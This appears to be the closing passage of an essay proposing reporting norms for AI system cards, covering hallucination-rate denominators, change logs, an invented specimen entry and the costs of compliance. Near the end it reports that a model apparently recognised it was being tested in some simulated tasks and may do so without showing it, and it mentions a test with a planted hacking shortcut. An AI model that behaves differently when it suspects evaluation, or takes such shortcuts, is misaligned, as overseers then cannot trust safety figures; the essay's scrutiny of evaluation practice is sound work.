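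Two later OpenAI documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026), have a section on conversations flagged by users, so that test has at least kept its name. The test with the planted hacking shortcut has a heading in the September card and the October 26 addendum, but none among the tests of restrictions in the October 7 update. Norm 8 would require a sentence explaining why. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) has its own change log, which is a good start on norm 11.

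A bridging run might have prevented an older contradiction in OpenAI's error rates for gpt-5-thinking. In its 2025 launch chart for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the model's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. According to the news site Aigazine, the later card for GPT-5.2 listed the same model's rates as about 1.1% and 7.3%, a drop of about three quarters in the first and a rise of about half in the second.

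Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the later test used thousands of prompts. The first chart implied about 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses. If responses still contained about 7.5 claims each, the later figures imply only about eight per 100 responses, spread over at least seven of them. Nearly all of those eight would have to be major, whereas most of the 34 can't have been unless they were tightly clustered in the same responses. OpenAI had probably changed how it divided responses into claims, or what it counted as major. Grading one set of responses under both the old and the new rules would have shown readers whether it had.

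### Anthropic's and Google's cards

Anthropic's 2026 cards meet several norms that the Astra section doesn't, though the evidence comes from different cards. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, includes results on a question set in twelve languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that the model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and was unsure about 55.2%. The other 32.7% were correct, so readers can calculate that the model was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted. Anthropic also made its false-premise test harder, but ran the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 on the new version so readers could still compare the models.

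In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic covers part of norm 5 with a default rule. Unless otherwise noted, every result comes from the final version of the model, with safeguards on. This saves a lot of repetition in a card of more than 190 pages. Anthropic also states that it ran most of the tests itself, and it credits outside testers where their work appears.

The July card does less well on norm 8. Its section on honesty has headings such as "Overconfidence" and "Lazy investigation", but none for "situational hallucinations", which were a family of tests in June. Anthropic may have moved those tests or dropped them for good reasons, but readers shouldn't have to search 190 pages to find out.

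These cards are no longer Anthropic's latest. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and lists Claude Opus 5.5, both newer than Opus 5.

The evidence on Google is older still. Reed and colleagues' comparison with STREAM included Gemini 2.5 Pro but covered only tests of chemical and biological risk, so it is weak evidence of how Google documents hallucinations in Gemini 4 Carbon, one of its current models. The evidence is too uneven to rank the three companies.

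### A specimen entry

Heron 2 is an invented model whose developer claims it rarely gives wrong answers to factual questions. An entry that followed the norms might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Primary metric, registered May 4 | Overall error rate: wrong answers divided by all questions asked |
| Test set | 1,000 questions, drawn at random from a private pool of 20,000 that contractors wrote from reference books |
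| Conditions | Release checkpoint, default effort, no search, safeguards on, no fallback model |
| Responses | 1,000 questions asked; a safeguard blocked 20; the model abstained on 230 and attempted 750 |
| Grades for the 750 attempts | 600 correct, 30 partially correct, 120 wrong |
| **Overall error rate** | **120/1,000 = 12.0% (95% interval 10.0% to 14.0%); 15.0% under the registered rule** |
| Accuracy | 600/1,000 = 60.0% |
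| Error rate among attempts | 120/750 = 16.0% |
| Error rate among non-correct responses | 120/400 = 30.0% |
| Net score | 60 − 12 = 48 |
| Grader | A named model from another company; two people rechecked 200 random grades and overturned four |
| Runs | One planned, one completed, one reported |
| Other factual tests | None planned, none retired |
| Rivals | None tested |
| Who ran it | The developer ran and paid for the test; no outsider could veto the entry |
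| Declared change, May 14 | The registered rule counted partially correct answers as wrong. After seeing the results, the developer gave them a separate class, because the grader had rejected answers such as "the 1840s" for 1843 |

The interval comes from the standard error of a proportion:

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000) = 0.0103, or 1.03 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.0 points on either side of 12.0%. This margin covers the random variation in which questions the developer drew from the pool, but not the grader's mistakes. Suppose three of the four overturned grades were wrong answers the grader accepted, and the fourth was a correct answer it rejected. The grader would then have undercounted errors by two in 200 responses, so the true rate would probably be about a point higher than 12.0%.

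The declared change matters more. Under the registered rule, the 30 partially correct answers count as errors, which makes the rate 150/1,000, or 15.0% (interval 12.8% to 17.2%). The developer had a sensible reason for the change, but made it after seeing the results, and it helped Heron 2. A cautious reader would judge the claim by the 15.0%. The 12.0% is more useful for comparing Heron 2 with models scored on tests that, like AA-Omniscience, put partially correct answers in a separate class.

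### Costs and ways to reduce them

Reporting norms could slow launches. Between September 3 and November 17, OpenAI published the Astra card, two appendices to it, an update, an addendum and a full card for GPT-6.2. A rule that delayed each of these by two weeks would be a serious burden. Most of the norms would take much less time, since the test software should already record the questions, settings and grades. Rechecking grades is slower. At three minutes per grade, each checker would need ten hours to recheck 200 grades.

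A developer could therefore mark the slow items "pending" at launch, then fill them in within 30 days and record the change in the log. The primary rate, its denominator and the test conditions should never be pending, because customers start making decisions on launch day.

**Leaked test items.** Under Norm 4, the developer reports a test's size and source and can keep the questions private. A few retired questions would show readers what the test is like. To deter later tampering, the developer could publish a hash of the full set or deposit the set with an outside body.

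Benchmark answers can also leak when a model can search the web. In the appendix to its Opus 5 card, Anthropic lists what it blocked during two benchmarks, presumably to stop the model from looking up published answers. Such a list is useful to other testers but could also help someone find the answers. A developer worried about this could share the list only with people who run the test.

**Hazardous detail.** A full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a description of a successful jailbreak could help someone repeat it. OpenAI already keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and publishes a summary. Under the norms, it could follow STREAM's arrangement and file the withheld details confidentially with an independent body, and mark the missing fields in the public entry.

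This exception should be narrow. Sample sizes, denominators and intervals rarely help an attacker, and OpenAI has already published intervals for its most severe biological prompts. The exception should hardly ever apply to a hallucination test of ordinary facts.

**Small developers.** A company with five employees can't pay for an outside evaluation before every release. It could follow only norms 2–5 and 11, and apply them only to the safety claims it chooses to make. It could also cite an outside tester's result and link to that tester's entry. Small tests are acceptable if the developer reports the confidence interval. With 400 questions, the margin is about three percentage points for an error rate of 12% and five for a rate of 50%.

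A developer could fill in every required line and still put its worst result on page 150. Some companies already report bad news more prominently. In the summary of its Opus 5 card, Anthropic says that the model "hallucinates factual claims slightly more" than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with plainly reporting regressions in jailbreak resistance among the main points of its GPT-6.2 card.

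The norms could require a system card's summary to list every primary metric that got worse. A developer might respond by choosing primary metrics that were sure to improve, so an outside evaluator should choose some of them. Auditors would still need to check for false numbers, which these rules would not catch.

### The norms that would help most

Reporting response counts, denominators, test conditions and a dated log of changes would probably resolve most of the contradictions in current safety figures. Counts and denominators would explain why one set of answers can produce several hallucination rates, and why Sol's failure rate on the automated-reviewer test differed between the launch post and the system card. Test conditions would explain why Fable 5 has two scores on GPQA Diamond and Astra has two on ARC-AGI-3. A log that kept old values would have shown when Astra's hallucination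 rate changed and, ideally, why. Developers already have this information when they publish a score.

Naming a primary metric in advance is the only one of the eleven norms that limits a developer's freedom to choose between figures, though it wouldn't reconcile two that are already public. It also takes more work, because somebody has to compare the plan with the result. It makes sense to start with the four norms that take little work and add this one for the claims that matter most to customers.

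Even perfect reporting would leave some contradictions. Two honestly reported runs of the same 400-prompt test can easily differ by three or four points. Two sound tests may rank a model very differently because they measure different behaviour. People will also still disagree about whether a model that declines half of all questions is safer or merely less useful.

The contradiction between tests and ordinary use is the hardest to remove. OpenAI found signs in Astra's written reasoning that it suspected a test in 8.83% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.75% of the original traffic. The figure for GPT-6 Sol in the simulated tasks was 4.76%. When OpenAI excluded every task where any of the compared models showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, barely different from 36% before the exclusion.

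Other developers should copy this useful check, but Mowshowitz thinks Astra also recognises tests when its output doesn't show it. If he is right, OpenAI could follow all eleven norms and still publish failure rates lower than its customers experience.
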